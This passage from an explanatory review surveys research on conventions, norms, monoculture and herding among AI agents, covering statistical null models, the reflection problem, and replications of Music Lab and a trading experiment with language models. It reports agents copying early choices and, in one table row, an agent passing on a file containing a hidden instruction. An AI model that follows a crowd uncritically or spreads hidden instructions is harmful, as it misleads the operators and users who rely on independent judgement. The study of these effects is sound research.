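Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but warn that it is "internal to the coordination process" and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. A group that settles on "gay" as its winning word has expressed no view about gay people, because the agents were choosing a label that would earn points and the prompt gave the words no context. The researchers also expect that preferences measured in this game could differ in more realistic tasks.

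Even with that caution, the results count against assuming that a convention is harmless because agents reached it freely. A hidden preference for one date format does no harm, but if agents are choosing between two software libraries, the same process could lead a large population to the less secure one every time. Whether the benefit of matching outweighs the risk of failing together is a separate question.

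### Testing for a norm

Agents that all do the same thing may have a convention, a norm or just a habit from training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that require no assumptions about what happens inside an agent.

- **Regularity.** Does behaviour in the population become less varied?
- **Social maintenance.** If agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the shared behaviour disappear? Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one water hole, but only because there is no other. Behaviour can also outlast the rewards and punishments that established it, so if it persists, researchers have to check whether the group maintained it earlier.
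- **Multiple outcomes.** If researchers run the population again under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on something else? In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between otherwise similar villages.

Small populations in the naming game can pass the third test, since different runs end on different words. Large ones often fail it because every run ends on the same word. Anagnou and Salge count only outcomes that a group actually reaches from similar starting points, so a large population can fail even if it might have kept the other word had it started there. By their standard, a convention can stop counting as a norm when more agents are added.

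These tests apply to whole populations. Researchers can also test why an individual agent complies by separately changing what it expects others to do and what it believes others think it ought to do, then checking whether its behaviour changes. This test rests on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between the two beliefs, which *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises.

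Take the agents that share a pool of computers and release each machine when a job ends. A researcher could give an agent different accounts of what the other agents do and what they expect. The predictions depend on why the agent releases its machines:

| What the agent learns about the others | Habit | Convention | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most release machines and expect others to | Releases | Releases | Releases |
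| Most release machines, but nobody minds if others don't | Releases | Releases | Releases less |
| Few release machines, but most think others should | Releases | Releases less | Releases less |
| Few release machines, and nobody minds | Releases | Releases less | Releases less |

The second row distinguishes a norm from a convention. The committed agents in the 2025 study changed only what others did, so the switches they caused are evidence against a habit but do not show whether the agents had a norm. Researchers do not yet seem to have run the full test on populations of AI agents.

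Researchers would need to rule out two other explanations. An agent may obey "the others expect you to release machines" as an instruction, as it might any sentence in its prompt. Researchers could test this by attributing the same expectation to agents in an unrelated pool, which should affect the agent much less if it is following its own group's norm. An agent told that few others release machines might also infer that releasing them causes problems. The prompt should therefore state the costs and benefits and keep them the same in every condition.

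Outside an experiment, nobody accurately tells an agent what others expect. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can work it out. It placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar space with five to nine scripted agents that shared an arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or how to queue. Nobody told the newcomer the rule, but a red cross appeared on any agent that broke it. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks in the same community, and the quickest route always broke the rule.

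The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from watching other agents follow the rule or get penalised for breaking it. Training the models on such tasks hardly improved this. In the naming game, by contrast, an agent directly loses points for every mismatch, so success there may be weak evidence that agents can pick up norms a newcomer has to learn by watching. The difficulty of learning by watching also complicates the belief test, because an agent that ignores a norm may not have noticed it. Researchers should therefore ask each agent what it thinks the others do and expect before interpreting its behaviour.

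## The view that convergence is overstated

Before researchers can say that agents agree too much, they have to decide how much agreement would be normal. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral way to decide this. Any figure for excess agreement depends on the null model and on which models and questions the researchers include, and reasonable researchers can choose differently. Garg and Raghavan helped make the case they now question. Raghavan wrote the paper on hiring algorithms with Kleinberg, and Garg worked on the study of shared mistakes by Kim and colleagues.

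Jo and colleagues use "monoculture" to mean excess agreement, whether or not the models depend on the same component. They accept that models often give the same answers, but question how much of that agreement needs a special explanation.

### Easy and hard questions

Suppose two agents take a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. Both agents are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones. On any given question, whether one agent errs has no bearing on whether the other does. Their expected agreement is

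- easy questions: 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%
- hard questions: 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%
- whole test: 72.5%.

Each agent is right 80% of the time overall, so the simple null model predicts that two such agents will agree 68% of the time. A researcher who knew only their overall accuracy would therefore report 4.5 percentage points of excess agreement, even though the agents decide independently.

If two agents have the same chance pᵢ of being right on question i, and that chance varies between questions, the simple prediction underestimates their agreement by twice the variance of pᵢ. Here the chances lie 15 percentage points on either side of 80%, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the error is 0.045.

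Differences in difficulty between questions also lower the effective number of agents. Across the whole test, these agents' errors have a correlation of 0.0225 / (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.14. Ten of them would count as only 4.4 independent agents, even though they answer each question independently.

### Estimating difficulty

Researchers rarely know in advance how hard a question is for an AI model, so they have to infer it from the results. *Item response theory*, which comes from the study of human exams, offers a way to do this. In the version that Jo and colleagues used most, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

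P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + bᵢ),

where Φ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θⱼ. The number bᵢ measures how easy the question is, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones.

If a is 1 for every question, a model with an ability of 1 will correctly answer 95% of the easy questions from the example (b = 0.64) and 65% of the hard ones (b = −0.61). A weaker model with an ability of 0 would correctly answer 74% of the easy questions and 27% of the hard ones.

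A program chooses the abilities and question values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. The researchers then calculate a *residual* for each answer, which is the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the predicted probability. On a hard question, each of the two agents has a residual of 0.35 if it is right and −0.65 if it is wrong. Multiplying the two residuals gives:

| Outcome | Probability if independent | Product of residuals |
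|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42.25% | 0.1225 |
| Both wrong | 12.25% | 0.4225 |
| One right, one wrong | 45.5% | −0.2275 |

These products average zero when weighted by their probabilities. If the agents were right together and wrong together more often than those probabilities imply, the average would be positive. The *residual correlation* is this average taken over all questions and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is zero for the two agents in the example, but it would be 0.14 if the null model had predicted 80% for every question.

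### What happened to the earlier correlations

Jo and colleagues compared four null models on data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied. One dataset covered 72 models and 14,042 questions, and the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. Two of the null models followed the baselines of Kim and of Goel, though the Goel version left out the models' stated probabilities, which Goel's full measure requires. The other two used item response theory, one treating every question as equally hard and the other letting difficulty vary.

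The first three, which all ignore difficulty, showed strong correlations between models. Allowing difficulty to vary shrank these correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, the residuals on each question roughly cancel out across models, which pulls the average correlation a little below zero. A slightly negative correlation therefore need not mean that two models avoid each other's mistakes.

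The ranking of model pairs by similarity stayed fairly stable across the null models. Claims that some pairs are more alike than others are therefore safer than claims about how much models in general agree beyond chance.

Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, because scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss the matching wrong answers that Kim's measure counts. A wrong option that most models choose then counts as a difficult item, and the null model predicts that models will choose it together. The results were similar when Jo and colleagues scored whole questions instead.

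### A null model that explains everything

If allowing for question difficulty removes much of the correlation, a null model should perhaps include other factors too. Some agents may be better at mathematics and others at reading, for example. There is no mathematical limit on how far researchers can take this. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the agents' results are correlated, some null model of independent agents reproduces it exactly.

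The proof defines a separate type of question for each of the 2ᵐ possible combinations of right and wrong answers from m models. Each type occurs as often as its combination does. Within a type, each model is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the models are trivially independent.

If ten agents copy one another perfectly and answer 80% of questions correctly, a null model can still explain every answer without any copying. The model needs only two types of question, one that all ten agents get right and one that all ten get wrong. This explanation is useless, but the table of results doesn't rule it out.

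The leaderboard data behaved as the theorem predicts. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of separate abilities given to each model from one to 64, the residual correlations shrank towards zero. But the smaller leaderboard has only 72 models, so 64 abilities is nearly one per model, and the good fit there is little evidence of why the models agree.

Researchers therefore have to justify each factor they add. With two abilities, the 72 models fell mostly along one line that tracked their overall accuracy, with little other structure. The 451 models formed distinct clusters that had little to do with accuracy. Jo and colleagues found no support for the idea that the clusters reflected specialisation in different types of question. The clusters seemed instead to match the models' origins, such as a common contributor or development process. Some of the similarity that others call monoculture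 therefore remained in the sceptics' analysis.

### How similar models hide their similarity

Which models are tested can matter as much as the choice of null model. Suppose ten copies of one model take a 100-question test, and all get the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong. A null model with one difficulty value per question will treat the 80 as very easy and the 20 as very hard. Its predictions are nearly perfect, so the residuals are close to zero and the copies show no excess correlation.

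If we add ten unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on every question, about eight of the twenty models will be right on each of the 20 questions the copies missed, so those questions no longer look impossible. The null model now predicts a success rate of about 40% on them, and all ten copies fall below it together. This makes the copies' correlation obvious, even though their answers haven't changed.

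Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from the smaller leaderboard, the residual correlations looked like noise, even though the models probably overlap in design and training. As they added other companies' models, the correlations among the OpenAI models rose.

They also trained simpler models, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone. Their correlations rose when the researchers added two other kinds of model, and rose again when they added 25 artificial models that had the same chance of success on every question. The artificial models made the questions look equally difficult, so difficulty explained less of the forests' agreement.

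Another theorem explains why varied data help. If h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least, the range of parameter values that fit the data almost equally well is at most a constant divided by √h wide, so quadrupling h halves that limit. When the models are nearly identical, h is tiny, and very different estimates of difficulty and ability fit the data about equally well.

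An operator whose agents all run on one company's models therefore cannot show that the agents are independent by comparing them only with one another. The same result is a reason not to read too much into a high correlation, since a researcher can raise it by adding models unlike the rest.

### Similarity without exclusion

Even real similarity between models may do less harm than the word "monoculture" suggests. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compares two common worries about automated decisions, which cannot both be fully true. One is that all models reject the same people, leaving them no alternative. The other is that equally accurate models disagree so often that a person's outcome depends on which model is used.

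Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions. Gorecki and Hardt conclude that the truth lies between the worry that models all make the same decisions and the worry that their decisions vary arbitrarily.

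Similar models rarely reject the same person unanimously, which is possible because the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often they all fail together. If five models judge 100 qualified applicants, for example, all five might accept 75 of them. For each of the other 25, four models reject the applicant and one accepts, with each model accepting a different five. Every model then rejects 20 applicants, and any two models reject 15 of the same people, compared with 4 if they erred independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.69, but every applicant is accepted by at least one model.

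One acceptance is enough for an applicant who can apply to all five employers, but not for someone who can apply to only two, or for a company that decides by majority vote. Rejection by every firm was more common in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, but each firm there turned down most of its applicants.

Sharing an algorithm can improve decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms could share one system that combines many independent assessments. In its hiring simulations, this arrangement did slightly better than separate algorithms and clearly better than an ordinary shared one. The firms would still reach the same verdict on each applicant, so a measure of agreement alone would not show the improvement.

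### When difficulty is itself the shared failure

Those who worry about monoculture have a strong reply, which is that a question can be "difficult" because all the models have the same defect. Suppose a fraudulent refund request fools every customer-service agent because their models learned the same bad habit. An analysis using item response theory will classify the request as a very hard case and find no excess correlation, even though the shops still lose the money.

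In the example with easy and hard questions, if ten of the agents vote, six or more are wrong on about 4.7% of questions, almost all of them hard. If each agent were right 80% of the time on every question, the figure would be 0.6%. The agents' errors are independent once the null model allows for difficulty, but the majority still fails about seven times as often as would be expected from their overall accuracy. An operator estimating how often the group will fail should therefore not adjust for difficulty.

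Numerical estimates can help distinguish a question that is merely hard from one that misleads every agent. On a hard question, some guesses should be too high and others too low, so averaging many of them should reduce the error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this with 15 open models and 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. On any given question, the errors of two copies of a model were uncorrelated, as the sceptics' null model assumes. But averaging 30 copies reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the copies had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question.

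Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69. Badly constructed questions would have the same effect, so this does not prove that shared training was responsible. Errors in the answer key were probably not the main cause, since removing the suspect questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

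Jo and colleagues' own experiments also support the reply. When they added different kinds of model, some of what had looked like difficulty turned out to be similarity among the models. The same could be true of a whole leaderboard. If every available language model learned from much the same web text, nobody has a sufficiently different model to add, and the reduced correlations may understate how alike the models are.

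One remedy is to estimate a question's difficulty from people instead. If competent people find a question easy and every model gets it wrong, the problem is probably in the models. But researchers have to choose which people to use, and Jo and colleagues note that a human baseline also commits them to a view of how varied answers should be.

The dispute is less relevant to whether agents follow one another. In an Asch-type experiment, agents answer the same question with and without seeing their peers' answers, so the question's difficulty cannot explain a change between the two conditions.

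### Choosing and defending a baseline

The practical advice from Jo and colleagues comes down to three steps.

1. Choose a null model that reflects what is already known about the task, and defend that choice.
2. Justify the set of models and questions, and include varied ones so that the estimates are stable.
3. Examine what the null model has absorbed and what remains, as with the clusters of models that shared an origin.

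A researcher studying the 100 agents choosing between software libraries might let difficulty vary between projects, since some projects may have an obvious choice of library. Adding agents from other companies would help distinguish an obvious choice from a shared preference. If the remaining correlations were strongest among agents with the same prompt, the next experiment would vary the prompt. The researcher should also report the results under a simpler null model, to show how much they depend on the adjustment for difficulty.

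These steps are much harder to follow when agents write free text. Researchers usually compare such answers by converting each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's content and style. Two similar texts have a similarity score close to 1. Liwei Jiang and colleagues used this method in 2025 to argue that language models had become an "Artificial Hivemind". They compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts.

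Unrelated prompts make a weak baseline, because two answers to one prompt share a topic even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level the original study treated as convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

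Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. The original study described two main groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. In the new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. In a set of answers from the original team, 90.2% did so and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The models were therefore more uniform on this prompt than two groups would suggest, but answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics tested.

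Neither of these studies compared the models with people answering the same prompts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did, and found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of 13 languages. In Basque, the people's answers were more alike. Comparing models with people gives better evidence of unusual similarity than using a fixed threshold, though the result depends on which people took part.

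The result can also depend on which feature of the text researchers measure. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that people submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle as AI assistants spread. The code itself became more alike, but there was no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did.

Jo and colleagues suggest testing whether embeddings from different models are independent once the null model accounts for factors such as topic and style. They acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to represent those factors, so free text still has no agreed equivalent of question difficulty.

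## How to separate following from shared origin

Agents that follow one another can produce the same records as agents that were built alike, but the two cases need different remedies. For example, 80 of 100 agents might choose an insecure library. If they are following a few early agents, correcting those few may be enough, but if the model they share tends to choose that library, the operator has to change the model or the instructions.

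### A measure of trading alike

Economists have faced this problem in stock markets for decades. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*, examined 769 funds, most of them pension funds, to see whether managers bought or sold the same stocks at the same time. They called this herding, and their measure of it is

herding in stock i = |pᵢ − p| − E|pᵢ − p|.

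Here pᵢ is the share of traders in stock i who bought it, and p is the expected share, usually the average across all stocks. The last term is the average gap that chance would produce if each trader independently bought with probability p.

Suppose researchers expect half of ten agents to buy a stock, but eight do. The raw gap is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.30. Ten agents flipping coins would split evenly only 24.6% of the time, and on average they would be 1.23 agents away from five, which is a gap of 0.123. The herding measure subtracts this chance gap from the raw gap, which gives 0.30 − 0.123 = 0.177. An even split would score −0.123, so researchers average the measure over many stocks.

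A common signal can produce the same score as copying. Suppose ten agents read the same analyst's report, which recommends buying half of all stocks and selling the other half. Each agent follows the report's recommendations 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Over many stocks, the measure averages about 0.18. Now suppose that, instead of reading the report, the ten agents see the trades of an eleventh agent, which buys or sells at random. They copy its trades 80% of the time and otherwise do the opposite. The ten agents' trades have the same pattern as before, so the measure again averages about 0.18, although the agents are now following another agent.

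Herding in human markets is also hard to attribute to copying. An earlier version of the pension fund study, *Do Institutional Investors Destabilize Stock Prices?* (1991), reports no substantial herding except in small stocks. Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, found a similar pattern among mutual funds from 1975 to 1994. In the six months after herds traded, the stocks they bought outperformed the stocks they sold by 4%. The managers could have separately learned the same good news, or some could have copied others who had learned it.

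Ren and colleagues found no study that applies this measure to AI agents trading in live markets. Applying it would show how often agents trade alike, but researchers would need other evidence to explain why.

The difference also matters when interpreting a run of identical choices. Suppose two analysts each recommend a stock based on separate signals that are right 70% of the time. The chance that the stock is good rises from 50% to 70% after the first recommendation and to 84.5% after the second. If both analysts instead repeated one AI forecast of the same accuracy, the chance would stay at 70% after the second, and a third analyst with an equally accurate negative signal should be undecided. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a trade-off, because a shared AI signal makes runs of identical choices more likely but each run weaker evidence.

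### The reflection problem

More data of the same kind may not help separate following from shared origin. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) distinguishes two reasons group members behave alike. They may each respond to what the group does (an *endogenous effect*), or they may have similar traits or face similar conditions (a *correlated effect*).

Charles Manski calls the difficulty of separating following from shared origin the *reflection problem*, and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell, however long they watched, whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or something else caused both.

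Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, set out a mathematical model of group influence, and a simple version of it shows why. Let an agent's lean be the number of percentage points by which it chooses X more often than half the time, and suppose that

agent's lean = a + s × (group's average lean),

where a is the lean that comes from the agent's model, instructions and inputs, and s is the strength of the group's influence. If all the agents have the same a, they all end up with the same lean, L. Then L = a + sL, and so

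L = a / (1 − s).

Suppose the agents choose X 80% of the time, 30 points above an even split. With no influence (s = 0), the agents' own lean must be 30 points. If s is 0.5, a lean of 15 points gives the same result, and if s is 0.8, a lean of 6 points does. All three explanations fit the records equally well, and recording more choices would not distinguish them. Isolating the agents would, because they would then choose X 80%, 65% or 56% of the time, respectively.

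Comparing several groups can help, but only if the traits that define the groups are moderately related to the traits that affect behaviour directly. If each team of agents runs on its own model, and that model also determines how the agents would behave on their own, the comparison fails. Manski also showed that researchers who don't already know who influences each person cannot infer this from behaviour alone. Logs of what each agent read would solve that part of the problem.

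### Why timing and contacts do not settle it

Checking who moved first, or whether agents in contact behave more alike than agents that are not, is generally not enough to separate following from shared origin. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Their example is a boy named Ian whose parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. The paper gives six reasons why Ian might say yes, and each has a counterpart among agents.

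| Reason | Ian and Joey | Two agents that choose library X |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Joey's example inspires Ian | One reads the other's choice and copies it |
| Infection | Joey gives Ian a parasite that suppresses fear | One passes on a file containing a hidden instruction |
| Shared behaviour | They became friends because both like jumping off bridges | The operator teamed them up because both already used X |
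| Recorded trait | They met in a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership list | The operator teamed them up because both run on the same listed model |
| Hidden trait | They met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same thrill-seeking | They read each other's posts because an unrecorded line in both prompts gives them similar interests |
| Outside cause | The bridge is collapsing | The rival library has stopped working |

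Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if something passes from Joey to Ian, as in the first two rows.

A hidden trait shared by some of the agents causes the most trouble, because it can look like influence. Suppose half of a population has an unrecorded line in its prompt and chooses X 80% of the time, while the other half chooses X 20% of the time and Y otherwise. Each agent reads posts from its own half 90% of the time, but no agent responds to what it reads. An agent will still choose X 64% of the time when the author of the post it read chose X, compared with 36% when the author chose Y. If the author always chose first, the data would look very much like influence.

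Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied the spread of obesity among friends, proposed a test based on one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry in apparent influence. It can appear when the people named as friends differ in some hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect on behaviour varies with its level.

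Researchers can also mistake following for shared origin. Shalizi and Thomas found that imitation alone can make a lasting trait predict behaviour it has nothing to do with. Suppose agents running on model A mostly read one another's posts. One of them picks X at random and the choice spreads. A researcher who then compares models will find that agents on model A use X, and may wrongly attribute this to the model itself.

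Researchers can measure influence if they record either every trait that affects the agents' choices or every trait that determines which agents are in contact. Both are easier with agents than with people, because operators can save prompts and assign contacts at random. Researchers who use old logs have to be confident that nothing relevant is missing from them.

### Running the same population many times

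In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment that avoids the problem by letting the same songs gain popularity separately in several groups. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them into separate "worlds". In eight of these, people saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, and in one independent world they saw no counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with the most downloaded songs at the top of a list. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, especially in the second experiment.

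Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment in October with 13 language models (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, 2026). They used 48 new songs made by a music generator, so no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents read lyrics instead of listening. Each had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

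Agents took turns. Each saw all 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw the counts beside titles in random order (weak influence)
- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw the counts with the most recommended titles at the top (strong influence).

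That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

A preference built into the model would favour the same songs in all 17 worlds. If a song succeeds in one influence world but fails in another with the same rules, shared origin cannot explain the difference. Chance might explain it, so Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the independent world into two groups of 720 and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times to see how much worlds would differ without influence.

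### What the three measures detect

*Divergence* compares an influence world with the independent one. If a song receives a share wᵢ of all recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ in the independent world, then

divergence = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all songs.

The measure is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count.

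*Unpredictability* compares influence worlds with one another. For each song, the researchers took the difference in its share between two worlds and averaged this over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. They then averaged these averages over the 48 songs.

A market with only two songs shows why researchers need both measures. The percentages are song A's share of recommendations.

| | Independent world | Influence world 1 | Influence world 2 | Divergence | Unpredictability |
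|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference, no following | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Following that always favours A | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Following whichever song leads early | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.60 |

World 1 looks the same in every row, so someone who observed only that world could not tell the three cases apart. The middle row resembles the naming game, where large populations settled on the same word every time even though individual agents had no preference.

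*Self-correction* means that later agents return to the choices they would make alone. To test for it, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, ranked the songs by recommendations in each half, and measured how closely each ranking matched the one from the independent world. A closer match in the later half indicates self-correction. The early winner can still lead in the running total when this happens.

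### More herding than people, and less correction

All 13 models diverged from their independent baselines in both influence conditions. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.28 points between two random halves of the independent world. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a 2.4-point difference is large.

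Hashemi and colleagues calculated the same measures for people, using the original Music Lab data. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. Models that don't work through a problem before answering diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models, which do, under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in that condition.

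Models with higher scores on a general index of ability also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. But there were only 13 models, and the reasoning models scored much higher on average (32.0, compared with 11.4), so it is hard to separate the effects of ability, reasoning and other differences in training. The correlations therefore do not show that ability itself protects against herding.

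In the less capable models, a few early agents largely decided the result. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with their shares among the later 690, while shares in the influence worlds correlated at only 0.118 with shares in the independent world. For GPT-5, the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815, so early agents still mattered, but the songs that did well were mostly those it also chose often in the independent world.

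People corrected themselves in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The average correlation between their rankings and the independent ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. For the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A model that stays close to its independent ranking from the start has little to correct, so a change near zero is more worrying for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the models might correct themselves after more than 720 agents.

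The independent worlds also show how much concentration comes from shared origin. The researchers measured inequality among songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has the entire share.

| | Inequality without influence | Increase under weak influence | Increase under strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
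| Reasoning models | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Other models | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

When choosing alone, reasoning models concentrated on the same songs more than other models did, and social influence increased their concentration the least. Models that herd less may therefore still produce very uniform results. The comparison with people is rough because the people heard different songs and could choose how many to try.

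### How far the song experiment reaches

Other settings changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the herding therefore comes from the limit on how many songs agents can read, because a song that nobody opens cannot get a recommendation. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random did not reduce their average divergence.

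People and models might choose the top songs in a sorted list simply because they come first. In the independent world, where the order was random, most models chose about equally from all parts of the list, while people strongly preferred the top. Some of the apparent herding among people under strong influence may therefore come from a habit of choosing from the top, and the true gap in herding between people and models could be larger than it appears. Listing the least popular songs first would test this.

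The main weakness is the comparison with humans. People heard music by unknown bands and downloaded it, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People in the weak-influence experiment saw a grid, whereas agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is necessary. Comparisons among the models are much more reliable, because all 13 did the same task.

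Each population ran on a single model, and the agents did not talk to one another. They had no right answer to find and were not rewarded for accuracy. An agent deciding what to recommend "to others" may reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what others like. Divergence from the independent world is good evidence of following, but it does not show that the agents chose worse songs.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

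In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found much less herding in a simulated market. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

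A stock turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and all earlier trades. They take turns to buy, sell or pass, and a program adjusts the price after each turn.

The agents had to state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. An agent counted as herding only if it would make the same trade either way and that trade matched the majority of earlier trades. This definition excludes "spurious herding", in which traders act alike because their private information happens to match.

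In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. In another, the price adjusts too slowly, so herding is sometimes profitable. The table gives the main results from a later draft, Hansen and Lee (2026).

| | People, herding never pays | Models, herding never pays | People, herding sometimes pays | Models, herding sometimes pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
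| Bought on good news and sold on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Same trade either way, with the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Same trade either way, against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions were choices not to trade on one or both signals. Hansen and Lee had to estimate how people split between trading with the crowd and trading against it, because the original study did not publish enough detail. The models herded less than the people did, but the people herded in only about one decision in twenty.

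The models' resistance was not always good judgement. In one round, the price had risen only to 62 after four buys, one sale and one pass. A trader with a signal knows that news about the stock has arrived and that most earlier trades came from people who also had signals. Working out the best response takes three steps.

1. Each buy multiplies the odds that the stock is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Three more buys than sales give odds of 2.26³, or 11.5 to 1.
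2. A bad signal multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7, which leaves about 5 to 1, or an 83% chance.
3. The stock is therefore worth about 83 on average even after bad news, so the trader should buy at 62 whatever the signal.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades. It valued the stock at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad signal. Across all the versions, agents valued the stock from the private signal alone in nearly two-thirds of their explanations.

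Hansen and Lee also tested a prompt that told the agents when herding would be profitable, and the agents then herded in 47% of decisions. Herding would have been the best choice in 82% of decisions, so the agents took more than half of their opportunities to herd. People, who had received no such advice, took about a tenth. The agents' average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 per decision. Their earlier independence was therefore easy to change, though some agents may simply have obeyed the prompt.

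Even the colours of the signals affected the agents' decisions. When green meant good news and red meant bad, agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. Swapping the colours reduced this to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news and sold on good. The swap would not have affected agents that only calculated expected values.

In a conference discussion of the work, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for AI agents outside the laboratory, since almost everything they can read is public. If every agent reads the same news, relying on its "own" information will not make it independent of the others. Liu also suggested that finance professionals who help train the models may have taught them not to herd.

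### Telling agents to follow the majority

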